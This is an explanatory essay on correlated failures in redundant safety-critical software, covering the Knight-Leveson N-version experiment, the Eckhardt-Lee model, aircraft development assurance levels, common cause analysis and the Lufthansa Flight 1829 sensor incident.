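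The programmers had found seven variables at risk of overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the real units with software models, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified.

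The board traced the shutdown rule to a culture of addressing only random hardware failures. The rule makes sense for those failures, because a working backup can take over from a broken unit. But both units ran the same code and measured the same motion, so if one failed on this trajectory, the other would almost certainly fail too.

Running identical copies of a program sometimes protects against software errors. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of their software and survived 82% of software-caused failures. Many bugs appear only in a particular internal state, and the two copies were rarely in exactly the same state.

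Isolation inside each unit might have saved Ariane 5. If the alignment calculation had run in its own partition, and its error had stopped only that partition, the unit could have kept measuring the rocket's orientation. The inquiry board recommended confining errors to individual tasks where feasible, never letting sensors stop sending their best estimates, and identifying every implicit assumption the software makes about the values it receives.

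### The Knight–Leveson experiment

One remedy is to give each unit different software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to one another. All the versions run on each input, and a voter takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

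Nancy Leveson and the computer scientist John Knight tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students worked from one specification, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

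Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared them with a reference program. Each input called for 241 true-or-false results, and a program failed if it got any of them wrong. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight programs did. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 inputs with more than one failure.

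The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ in borderline cases. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, because the angle at the chosen point can be 0° or 180°. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 cases where the second did.

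### The dispute

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics described the work of the experiment's student programmers as a casual classroom exercise, and conjectured that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They also argued that their own experiments had given different results.

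Knight and Leveson replied to critics that their programs failed on an average of only 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in the UCLA experiment that had published a comparable figure. The later UCLA experiment counted identical faults but did not test whether failures were independent, and programs with unrelated faults can still fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics ran a statistical test of independence on 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

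A stronger objection from the critics is that Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever most of its versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed. In some systems, detecting a disagreement is enough to prevent harm. A Swedish railway system, for example, turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed, which is reasonable for a flight control computer but less so for a railway signal.

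Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that separately written versions fail independently, but only for one small program, and they warned that the result might not extend to others. Some readers drew a broader conclusion than the experiment supports, but Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming never works.

### Why independent work does not give independent failures

Programmers who never communicate can still write programs whose failures are related. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains this mathematically. It treats a program as a random choice from all those that programmers might write for a given specification. The probability that such a program fails on input x, written θ(x), measures how difficult that input is to handle correctly.

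Now choose two programs independently:

1. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x). The programmers worked independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. Nobody knows in advance which input will occur, so the overall probability of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. This average is written E[θ²].
3. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

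P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term, (E[θ])², is the estimate engineers get by assuming independence and multiplying the two average failure probabilities. The second term, the variance, is the error in that estimate. A variance cannot be negative, so on average two versions never do better than independence predicts. They match the prediction only if every input is equally difficult.

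Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program has a probability θ = 0.1 of failing on a hard input, and no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails on an average of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs. If two programs failed independently, the probability of both failing on the same input would be 0.001² = 10⁻⁶, but the model gives 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times higher. If the first program has failed, the input must be hard, so the second program's chance of failing is 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000.

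Failures in this example are dependent because some inputs are harder than others, even though 90% of programs handle the hard ones correctly. Eckhardt and Lee's own example used programs with an average failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and inputs with a few levels of difficulty. A majority vote needed 17 versions to bring its failure probability below 10⁻⁹, whereas five would have been enough if the versions had failed independently.

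A majority vote can fail more often than a single program on inputs that most programmers get wrong. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a vote among three fails with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%, and adding more programs raises this further.

The model describes averages over many possible programs, so a particular pair may do much better or worse than average, and may even fail on entirely different inputs. It also cannot predict the reliability of a new system, because measuring θ(x) requires a large collection of programs for the same task.

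### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or kinds of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

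P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the joint failure probability is then below the independent value. In the earlier example, suppose method B also has 1% hard inputs with θ = 0.1, but only half of them are also hard for method A. The joint failure probability falls from 10⁻⁴ to 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, and it would be zero if there were no overlap.

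A different method is not always a good choice. If B's programs fail on 30% of its hard inputs instead of 10%, the joint probability rises to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is worse than using method A twice. Littlewood and colleagues also currently see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project, because developers rarely know which inputs each method handles badly.

### Three sources of shared error

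Different teams can make the same mistake because they share a specification, find the same parts of the problem difficult, or hold the same false belief about the environment. These causes need different remedies.

| What the teams share | Example | A remedy that could help |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | The text is ambiguous, and several teams read it the same wrong way | Separate specifications by different authors, compared with each other |
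| Difficulty | Programmers forget one of the two ways three points can lie in a line | Methods with different strengths |
| Beliefs about the environment | Everyone assumes that a rocket's horizontal velocity will stay within the old range | Realistic data in the specification and the tests |

Knight and Leveson did not think their specification had caused any of the common faults. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) and found that the same specification does not make clear which of two ways of measuring an angle to use. As with the cosines, the two are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Knight and Leveson had blamed the cosine mistake on poor knowledge of numerical analysis, while Ron and colleagues blamed the angle mistake on the specification. Whether a fault comes from a difficult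 problem or an unclear specification is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

Most of the AI agents' failures came from the difficulty of the task. Many of the programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle sometimes contains them. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents made this mistake.

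Adding teams does the least to remove false beliefs about the environment. If Ariane 5 had used two independently written programs, the second might have stored the horizontal value differently and avoided the overflow. But both teams would have received a specification without the new trajectory, and both would have had to shut the processor down after any error. Testers may share the false belief too, and then they will not write the test that would expose it.

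Keeping teams apart can make errors in the requirements more likely. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against such errors.

### How much diversity helps

Both experiments with the interceptor program show that diverse versions still reduce risk, but by less than they would if they failed independently. The figures are per million inputs.

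| | Knight and Leveson, students | Ron and colleagues, AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which at least two versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, predicted from independence | About 126 | About 115 |
| Average failures of a single version | About 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of three versions with a majority vote | About 40 | 131 |

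Voting among three of the students' programs reduced failures by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have reduced failures by a factor of roughly 600.

The average for the AI agents combines two very different outcomes. About 68% of the three-version systems never failed. The others failed on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419, so voting nearly always either removed all the failures or left about 400. Voting was most useful for protecting against a very bad version, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times.

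Voting among versions also had limited benefit on a wider range of tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. Voting among three or five versions achieved 43 to 44% of the improvement expected if the versions had failed independently. This fell below 30% when all the versions came from the same model. Changing the programming language made less difference than changing the model, and changing the instructions made almost none.

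These averages do not establish how reliable a particular system is. Some of the three-version systems in the 1986 experiment were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. Testing the finished system becomes impractical at the reliability that aviation requires. To be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 500,000 years. If two versions failed independently, each could fail about once in 32,000 hours, and both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Showing that one version meets this rate would take about 146,000 hours of testing, which 17 test rigs could complete in a year.

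Assuming that versions fail independently lets engineers replace an impossible test with a feasible one, but the feasible test measures only how often each version fails and provides little information about how often they fail together. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted. Airbus used diverse software in the A320 family only as an additional reason for confidence, and the airplane's certification did not depend on it.

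## Functional independence as a reason to lower assurance levels

Experiments cannot establish how rarely two critical programs fail together. Even so, if a catastrophe would require errors in two sufficiently different functions, an aircraft manufacturer may develop one or both of them to a lower assurance level than would otherwise be required. A component's assurance level then depends partly on another component and on premise 4 of the containment argument, that the two fail independently.

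*ARP4754A Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2010), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, sets out the rules for lowering assurance levels on the basis of functional independence. The FAA recognises the ARP4754 guidelines as one acceptable way to limit development errors, though manufacturers may propose others.

### Functions, items and failure sets

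An airplane's *functions* are the jobs it has to do, such as slowing down on the runway, and its *items* are the pieces of hardware and software that do them. The *function development assurance level* (FDAL) sets how rigorously engineers develop a function, including its requirements, and the *item development assurance level* (IDAL) sets how rigorously they develop an item of software or electronic hardware. In the Warsaw accident, the braking software did what its specification required, so a higher IDAL would not have helped. More rigorous work on the braking function might have exposed the bad rule in that specification.

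*Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (Beland, 2008) defines a *functional failure set* as a function or item, or a specific group of them, whose failures or errors lead to a given failure condition. A single error can be enough to cause the condition if the set has one member, but if it has two, both must go wrong. Beland, a Boeing engineer, co-led the writing of the assignment rules, according to *Steven Beland*, a biography from ALPA, an airline pilots' union.

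A second member justifies a lower level only if it is independent of the first, and the rules recognise two kinds of independence:

- *Functional independence* means that the members are different functions with different requirements. It protects against mistakes in a requirement and against two teams misreading the same one.
- *Item development independence* means that the members are items with different designs. It protects against errors in the design, the programming language or the development tools.

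Functional independence does not imply item independence, or vice versa. Separate teams programmed the two channels of the A330's flight control computers to perform the same calculation, so by these definitions the channels were at best independent items, not independent functions.

Beland lists redundancy and installation among the attributes that don't affect a program's assurance level, so a manufacturer cannot lower the level merely by moving the program to a physically separate box.

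### The options for a catastrophic failure condition

Gozay Gurbuz (2017), in *Software Safety*, reproduces the assignment table from ARP4754A. For a catastrophic failure condition, the permitted levels are as follows.

| Functional failure set | Permitted levels |
|---|---|
| One member, or several that are not independent | A |
| Two or more independent members, option 1 | A for one member, at least C for the others |
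| Two or more independent members, option 2 | B for two members, at least C for any others |

Level C is only the minimum for the remaining members. If an error in one of them could cause a hazardous condition on its own, that member needs level B. Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues confirm the two options and the limit of two levels below the original in *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*. For a hazardous condition, every level in the table moves down by one.

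Beland told an FAA conference that even if two items can be at level B, the manufacturer must still develop and integrate the overall function to level A. Engineers sometimes summarise option 2 as "two Bs make an A", which leaves out the work of combining the two members.

The summary also seems to allow repeated substitution, which the rules forbid. Beland used the name "DALgebra" for the reasoning that if two Bs can replace an A, and two Cs can replace a B, then four Cs can replace an A. No matter how many times engineers divide a function whose failure would be catastrophic, they must use the catastrophic row of the table, so each division must still include one member at level A or two at level B.

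Manufacturers have a financial reason to use the options. Sorokos and colleagues illustrate this with invented costs of 50 units for a member at level A, 40 at B and 20 at C. Two members at level A would cost 100 units, two at level B would cost 80, and one at A with one at C would cost 70. A large system can have hundreds of thousands of possible assignments, because one component may belong to many failure sets, so Sorokos and colleagues wrote software that searches for a cheap one. In *DALculus*, Bieber, Delmas and Seguin describe another tool that checks or optimises assignments.

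Sorokos and colleagues' tool can account for a shared power supply or data source if engineers include it in the model, but it cannot detect that two teams hold the same false belief about wet runways.

### Brakes with thrust reversers as a backup

Gozay Gurbuz gives the example of an airplane with wheel brakes and thrust reversers. Losing both during landing would cause a high-speed overrun, which is classified as catastrophic. The functional failure set has two members, the brakes and the reversers, and their functions are quite different. The manufacturer may therefore develop the brakes to level A and the reversers to level C, or both to level B.

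But the same functions can also cause a catastrophe by acting at the wrong time. During take-off, the airplane reaches a speed called V1, after which it may not be able to stop within the runway. If the brakes or the reversers come on after that, the airplane may be unable either to take off or to stop. Either function can cause this alone, so there are now two failure sets with one member each. Both functions therefore need level A, which overrides the lower levels from the first analysis, because a function must meet the level required by every failure condition it contributes to.

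The backup helps if the brakes do nothing, but it cannot prevent them from braking at the wrong time. A monitor that detects and blocks wrong commands might prevent this. Gozay Gurbuz therefore keeps the braking function at level A but assigns level B to both its command software and an independent monitor program. The manufacturer still saves some work on the software, but none on the braking requirements.

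### What happens when the two functions share something

This example covers only the loss of both the brakes and the reversers on landing. Suppose the manufacturer chose level B for each, and both rely on the same sensor unit, which contains software, to detect whether the airplane has landed. If the software wrongly reports that the airplane is still flying, neither function will work. The sensor unit is a failure set with one member, so its software needs level A. The brakes and reversers can stay at level B if engineers can still show that they are functionally independent.

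Raising the software's level does not protect against hardware failures. The FAA does not allow designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, so the designers would need at least a second sensor unit. If both units ran the same software, it would still need level A, because one error could stop both. A sensor simple enough to test and analyse completely is easier to deal with, since EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) accepts such testing and analysis as equivalent to level A.

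Separate sensors would not help if the two functions shared a bad requirement. Suppose each specification says to treat the airplane as landed only when both main shock absorbers have compressed. If the airplane touches down on one leg, neither function will activate, even if every sensor is accurate and every program is correct. The manufacturer can no longer claim functional independence, so both functions need level A.

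The software that carries out the requirement might still qualify for lower levels if two teams designed it differently. Beland distinguishes four cases, which give these levels for the loss of both functions:

| | Independent items | A shared item |
|---|---|---|
| Different requirements | Functions at A and C, or B and B; items at A and C, or B and B | Functions at A and C, or B and B; shared item at A |
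| The same requirements | Both functions at A; items at A and C, or B and B | Everything at A |

If the shared item is a computer, engineers must also check that its partitions keep the two functions independent. Partitioning can support a lower assurance level, but it cannot make two copies of one requirement independent.

In the top-left case, Beland tells engineers to check combinations of functions and items as well, and to reassign the levels if errors in level C work could together disable both functions. Suppose engineers develop the braking function to level A but its software to level C, and the reverser function to level C but its software to level A. The two functions satisfy option 1, and so do the two software items. However, an error in the braking software and another in the reverser requirements would together disable both functions, and both the software and the requirements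 were developed only to level C.

The A320 landing in Warsaw shows how hard it is to judge whether functions are independent. The reversers and brakes were both late because the rules for both worked promptly only if the airplane pressed firmly on a runway with good grip. Yet they would have looked more independent than the functions in this example, because their rules were different and used different signals.

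### How different is different enough?

SAE International replaced ARP4754A with ARP4754B in December 2023. The core development principles carried over, according to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*. The detailed rules for assigning FDALs and IDALs moved to the companion document, SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023). Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* describes an appendix dedicated to these rules.

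Manufacturers had complained that authorities in different countries used different criteria for errors that affect several components at once. The Brazilian, European, US and Canadian authorities responded with a joint report in 2025, the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*. It treats two functions as independent if their intended behaviour, described in enough detail, is sufficiently different.

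The authorities explain more clearly what does not count as a difference between functions. Writing a requirement as text in one specification and as a diagram or model in the other does not make the functions different. If the requirements themselves differ, engineers can keep the two sets in separate files or in two sections of one file.

They also list characteristics that may help to show that a backup is different enough:

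- It is intended to behave differently.
- Its behaviour is simpler.
- It uses few sensors.
- It handles its input signals in a different way.

A direct control mode is a good example of such a backup. The primary function might calculate how far to move the elevators from the pilot's command, the airspeed and the angle of attack, while the backup moves them in proportion to the pilot's command alone. A false angle of attack reading, or a mistake in the rule for using it, could cause the primary function to move the elevators incorrectly without affecting the backup. A false reading of the sidestick's position could still affect both functions if they used the same sensor. In a hypothetical example, the authorities reject a flap system design in which one processor runs both a flap function and its monitor.

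The first characteristic on the list is nearly the same as the definition, and the others are matters of degree. The authorities do not say how many sensors two functions may share or how much simpler a backup must be. They acknowledge that it is hard to set clear criteria for how different two functions must be to cover every possible common error. A manufacturer therefore has to persuade its certifying authority, and the authorities advise starting that discussion early.

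### Are two functions at level B as safe as one at level A?

The case for the rule is that even the most rigorous development process can miss an error. A missed error may lead directly to a catastrophe when everything depends on one function, but a different backup may let the airplane survive it. According to a note to the assignment table, authorities may ask manufacturers for extra evidence when a set has only one member, which suggests that the drafters had doubts about relying on level A alone.

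Option 1 is fairly easy to defend because losing both a level A function and its level C backup cannot be more likely than losing the level A function. The backup could still introduce a new hazard by acting when it should not, which requires a separate analysis.

Option 2 is harder to defend because neither member has level A. Let *a* be the probability that a level A function fails because of a development error in a given hour, and *b* the same probability for a level B function. Let *c* be the probability that the second level B function fails when the first does. Both level B functions then fail with probability *bc*, so the pair is safer than the single level A function if

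*c* < *a*/*b*.

If a level B function fails ten times as often as a level A function, the pair is safer than a single level A function as long as the second function fails in fewer than one in ten of the cases in which the first does (*c* < 0.1). The two functions can therefore be far from fully independent. At *c* = 0.01, the pair fails a tenth as often as the single function. But if both contain the same wrong requirement, *c* could be close to 1, and the pair would fail almost ten times as often. In the earlier example of Eckhardt and Lee's model, *c* was 0.1, so the pair would fail exactly as often as the single function.

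Nobody can measure *a*/*b* or *c* for a new airplane. Beland complained that people had often wrongly linked assurance levels to probabilities. Boeing similarly complained to EASA that proposed wording could suggest a relationship between a function's level and its probability of failure.

EASA proposed making the level of confidence in the development process a safety objective. It reasoned that, for development errors, "extremely improbable" could translate into level A. Airbus replied that assigning levels was not a safety objective, and asked EASA to recognise that manufacturers can take credit for a system's architecture. EASA withdrew the proposal as too controversial, but pointed out that its guidance would still let manufacturers consider architecture when choosing levels.

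Engineers reached the two-B option by agreement rather than by calculation. Beland's slides describe the January 2008 draft as a "delicate consensus", which later meetings strengthened. A group of software specialists from the certification authorities still had concerns. Beland answered that two Bs "don't easily make a Level A function" and that the committee was not endorsing N-version programming.

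The lack of measurements also weakens the case for a single level A function. Given that uncertainty, a simpler second function that uses different information probably protects better than the extra work that separates level B from level A. This argument is much weaker if the two functions share sensors, requirements or assumptions about how the airplane will land.

Comparing two level B functions with one level A function can also make the rule look better than it is. If the manufacturer would have built both functions anyway, the alternative is two different functions at level A, which should be at least as safe. The lower levels then save money without making the airplane safer. The case for the rule is stronger if the manufacturer adds a backup only because the lower levels make it cheaper.

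Later changes can also invalidate a lower assurance level. If an upgrade made the reversers detect a landing by the same rule as the brakes, level B would no longer be enough for the braking function, even though nobody had changed the brakes. Engineers would have to notice the new connection and reassess both functions.

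## Common cause analysis, the conventional answer

Aircraft engineers use a set of methods called *common cause analysis* to find hidden connections between functions that are supposed to be independent. It is the best conventional reply to the attack on premise 4. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a single failure includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, so two computers that might stop for the same reason count as one until there is evidence that they are independent.

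The same guidance lists partitioning among the ways to establish independence. It also does not allow a common cause to defeat both a component and whatever is meant to contain its failure. Engineers would therefore have to consider flaws in the kernel of a partitioned computer.

### Zones, outside events and shared errors

*Zonal safety analysis* examines which pieces of equipment are close together. Engineers check each zone of the airplane, such as a wheel well or an equipment bay, for bad installation, interference between systems and likely maintenance errors. *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)* (Jones and Wilson, 2016) describes a zonal hazard as an unsafe interaction between systems caused by their relative position. Suppose two flight control computers share a rack above a power converter. The wiring diagram shows no link between the converter and the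 computers, but heat from the converter could push both computers past their temperature limit even when the converter is working normally. The conventional method therefore covers a gap in STPA, the critics' method, because STPA's control structure usually leaves out physical relationships like this one.

*Particular risks analysis* starts with an event outside the systems under study, such as a fire, a bird strike or a burst tyre. According to AFuzion's *ARP4761A Introduction*, each risk should get its own study of the simultaneous or cascading effects that might violate independence. For Concorde, engineers would have traced where pieces of a burst tyre could go and found that they could hit the fuel tanks in the wing. The usual protection is to duplicate important systems and keep the copies apart, but this is not always possible. In the joint report of the four aviation authorities,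 the Certification Management Team gives the example of a rotor fragment from one engine hitting another. Moving equipment away from one danger can also put it in the path of another.

*Common mode analysis* looks for a failure or error that affects several components at once. Engineers collect the claims of independence on which the safety assessment relies, then test each one with a questionnaire adapted to the project. For the Boeing 787's generator control units, the claim would be that the four will not all stop at once. The engineers would have to note that the units run the same software, and should then ask what could trigger an error in all of them at once. Switching the units on together is one possible trigger, but the method depends on an engineer thinking of it.

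The 2023 standard ARP4761A also made *cascading effects analysis* a formal method, according to Jama Software and DMD Solutions' *Release of ARP4754B*. This analysis traces the effects of a problem from one system to the next. In an invented example, an electrical failure switches off one display and an airspeed sensor's heater. The sensor ices up, and its false readings make the autopilot disconnect. The pilots must fly by hand in cloud with one display and unreliable airspeed readings. Analysts who studied each system separately might rate each effect as minor or major, but the FAA warns that such effects can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

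### Error minimisation and error tolerance

The four authorities found that the standard's common mode analysis gives limited help with development errors. Their 2025 report therefore recommends a separate, more detailed assessment for large airliners, based on the distinction between minimising these errors and tolerating them.

*Error minimisation* means leaving as few errors as possible in the certified design, for example by developing it to a high assurance level and keeping it simple. *Error tolerance* means designing the system to limit the harm if an error remains. For example, a monitor may detect the resulting failure and hand control to a different function.

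The authorities require manufacturers both to develop functions rigorously and to design systems that tolerate any remaining errors. They expect engineers to consider what happens if a function developed to level A still contains a mistake. Tolerance alone would be weak, because two carelessly developed functions could contain so many errors that they often failed together.

In the assessment, engineers start from a design in which no single hardware failure can cause a catastrophe, then look for a single development error that could undo this protection.

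### Error trees

One way to search is with an *error tree*. It resembles a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An error tree uses development errors in place of random failures, and the authorities allow no probabilities in it. The steps are roughly these:

1. Take a catastrophic failure condition, such as losing the flaps without any warning to the pilots.
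2. Work backwards to the errors that could contribute. Here, one error must disable the flaps and another must disable the warning.
3. List each error or combination of errors that would be enough.
4. For each combination, consider whether one mistake could produce all its members.
5. Identify what would contain the effects, add protection where it is feasible, and record any exposure that remains.

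The authorities illustrate this with a hypothetical flap system that has a command channel and a monitoring channel. They stress that the verdicts are illustrations and do not set policy.

| Errors considered together | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requirements for the flap motor command and for the cockpit warning | Acceptable | Different suppliers develop different functions |
| Software errors in the command and monitoring channels | Acceptable | The channels have different requirements, separately developed software and different processors |
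| Errors in identical input/output chips in the two channels | Acceptable | A checksum exposes the corrupted flap position, and the flight controls use a safe default |
| Loss of the flap brake release and of the monitor for unresponsive flaps | Not acceptable | An error in one processor can cause both |

The last combination first appeared in the tree as two separate errors. Only the fourth step showed that both errors could come from the same processor, so the designers would have to change the system.

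Some of the favourable verdicts depend on conditions that may not hold. A checksum protects the flap position from a faulty chip only if the position was right when the software computed the checksum. On Qantas Flight 72, the air data unit added a correct parity bit to a mislabelled value. Different functions can also rely on the same false assumption, as the brakes and reversers did in Warsaw.

An error tree shows engineers what would happen if a particular function contained a mistake. It does not find mistakes, but it is useful because engineers don't have to guess what the mistake would be. The result depends heavily on how they divide the system into functions. If they treat all the computing in a flight control system as one function, they cannot see whether an error in the normal control mode would also disable the switch to a backup mode.

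Dividing the system too finely causes a different problem. Regulators warn that individual filters and limiters may each look simple and possibly free of errors, while the potential for error lies "perhaps mostly" in how they interact. In the A330's angle-of-attack filter, for example, each rule was easy to understand, but together the rules let a false value through. On this point the regulators agree with critics such as Leveson, who makes much the same argument about safety as an emergent property.

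### Judging the protection that exists

A monitor makes a system tolerant of an error only if that error cannot also disable the monitor or its response. The manufacturer must describe which cases the monitor covers, including its thresholds, its timing and the phases of flight in which it works. A protection can also have its own defect, as the 787's check on the age of network messages did.

Diversity also has to suit the type of error, because using different compilers does not protect two channels from a wrong requirement that they share. The authorities therefore prefer protection at a high level of the design, where it can catch errors from many sources. They recognise that it may be hard to write two different specifications for the rules that turn a pilot's commands into control movements. A monitor of the whole airplane's behaviour may be more practical. Added protection can introduce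 new errors, so engineers must assess it too.

For each claim of independence, the manufacturer records what could defeat it, the possible effects, the type of error and the available protection. The manufacturer must also identify and justify any remaining exposure. Long service, demonstrated simplicity, additional testing and crew procedures can support the justification, but none counts as tolerance.

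The authorities are especially doubtful about relying on pilots to handle errors. To show that a crew could handle one, engineers need a well-defined scenario. If they know the scenario that well, they can probably design better protection against it.

The authorities admit that the assessment is "inherently subjective" and depends on experienced judgement. They also accept that full tolerance may be impractical for the most complex systems, such as fly-by-wire controls, in which computers process the pilots' commands. Manufacturers must then reduce the exposure as far as practical, but no fixed test defines how much may remain. The four authorities could agree on a method, but thought that agreeing fully on which results to accept would require overly prescriptive rules.

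### Lufthansa Flight 1829

A 2014 incident is a good test of common cause analysis because the airplane had three angle-of-attack sensors and a rule for rejecting a bad one. On 5 November, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people aboard was climbing out of Bilbao. Two of the three sensors froze in position within about ten minutes of take-off, according to the German accident investigator's interim report (BFU, 2015). The flight recorder showed 4.2° for sensor 1 and 4.6° for sensor 2.

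#### How two frozen sensors outvoted a working one

The elevator and aileron computers compared each air data unit's reading with the average of all three and rejected any unit whose reading was too far from it. As long as units 1 and 2 passed this check, the computers used only those two units' readings in later calculations.

If sensor 3 correctly read 1.5°, the average of the three readings would be (4.2 + 4.6 + 1.5) / 3, or about 3.4°.

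| Sensor | Reading | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, frozen | 4.2° | 0.8° |
| 2, frozen | 4.6° | 1.2° |
| 3, working | 1.5° | 1.9° |

With an assumed threshold of 1.5°, the computers would reject the only working sensor, and a different threshold would not solve the problem. If sensor 3 reads *t*, it is 2(4.4 − *t*)/3 from the average, and sensor 2 is (5.0 − *t*)/3 from it. Both distances are 0.4° at *t* = 3.8°, and below that angle sensor 3 is always the farthest from the average. Any threshold above 0.4° would therefore reject the working sensor first as the true angle fell. Taking the middle of the three values would not help either, because the middle value here is the frozen 4.2°.

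The computers did not reject unit 3 until 62 seconds after the crew disconnected the autopilot and the nose began to drop, so the vote did not start the descent. Until the vote, sensor 3 had served only as a check on the other two, and the check had not triggered.

#### Why the airplane descended

The A321 has a protection that lowers the nose if the angle of attack reaches a limit, which falls as the Mach number rises. The frozen readings were harmless at first because they were below the limit, but the limit dropped below them as the airplane accelerated. At Mach 0.675 the limit was 4.2°, and Airbus calculated that the computers were using an angle 0.3° above it.

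The co-pilot had noticed something wrong with the speed display and disconnected the autopilot, which let the protection act immediately. The nose went from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it, and the airplane was soon descending at about 4,000 feet per minute. The co-pilot pulled the sidestick back by up to three-quarters of its travel, but the descent continued. The captain took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, roughly 4,000 feet below where the descent began.

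EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) warned that in the worst case even pulling the sidestick fully back would not stop the descent. While the protection is active, the sidestick's position sets a target angle of attack, and a full pull sets it to the highest angle the computers allow. That maximum falls as the Mach number rises. If it drops below the frozen reading, the computers will keep lowering the nose despite the full pull.

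The crew had to keep pulling for almost an hour. They found no suitable procedure in their handbook, and a maintenance message pointed to sensor 3, which was the working one. They switched off unit 3, saw no improvement and switched it on again. Technicians on the ground examined the readings and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, the computers had only one accepted unit left and changed to a mode without the protection. The pilots landed the airplane safely, but they needed help from the ground to find the cause, which supports the authorities' doubts about relying on crews.

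#### Whether the analysis could have found it

Common mode analysis should identify this hazard. The design relied on sensors 1 and 2 not being wrong at the same time, but they were the same model and were exposed to the same weather. The BFU found no damage or contamination that explained the blockage. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* attributed the blockage to water freezing under part of the vanes.

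Engineers also had earlier evidence that the sensors could fail together. In 2008, an A320 crashed near Perpignan after water from a rinsing three days earlier froze inside sensors 1 and 2, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The French accident report, quoted in Code7700's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*, describes the sensors sticking at almost identical positions. On another Airbus, all the sensors became blocked during a climb, which activated the protection. The FAA issued an emergency directive, and by early 2013 EASA had ordered airlines to remove the type of cone-shaped mounting plate fitted to that airplane's sensors.

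That remedy addressed only one cause of blocked sensors. After the Lufthansa incident, EASA required a newer make of sensor in positions 1 and 2 on the affected airplanes, although some could keep the older make in position 3. An airplane with both makes has some diversity, but its computers normally use sensors 1 and 2, which are now the same make. If both froze at similar angles, they could still outvote sensor 3 under the old rule.

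Better monitoring was a broader solution because it did not depend on why the sensors had stopped moving. In 2016, the FAA required software that could better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. In 2019, it required another upgrade with improved monitoring, which it estimated would cost up to $8,225 per airplane.

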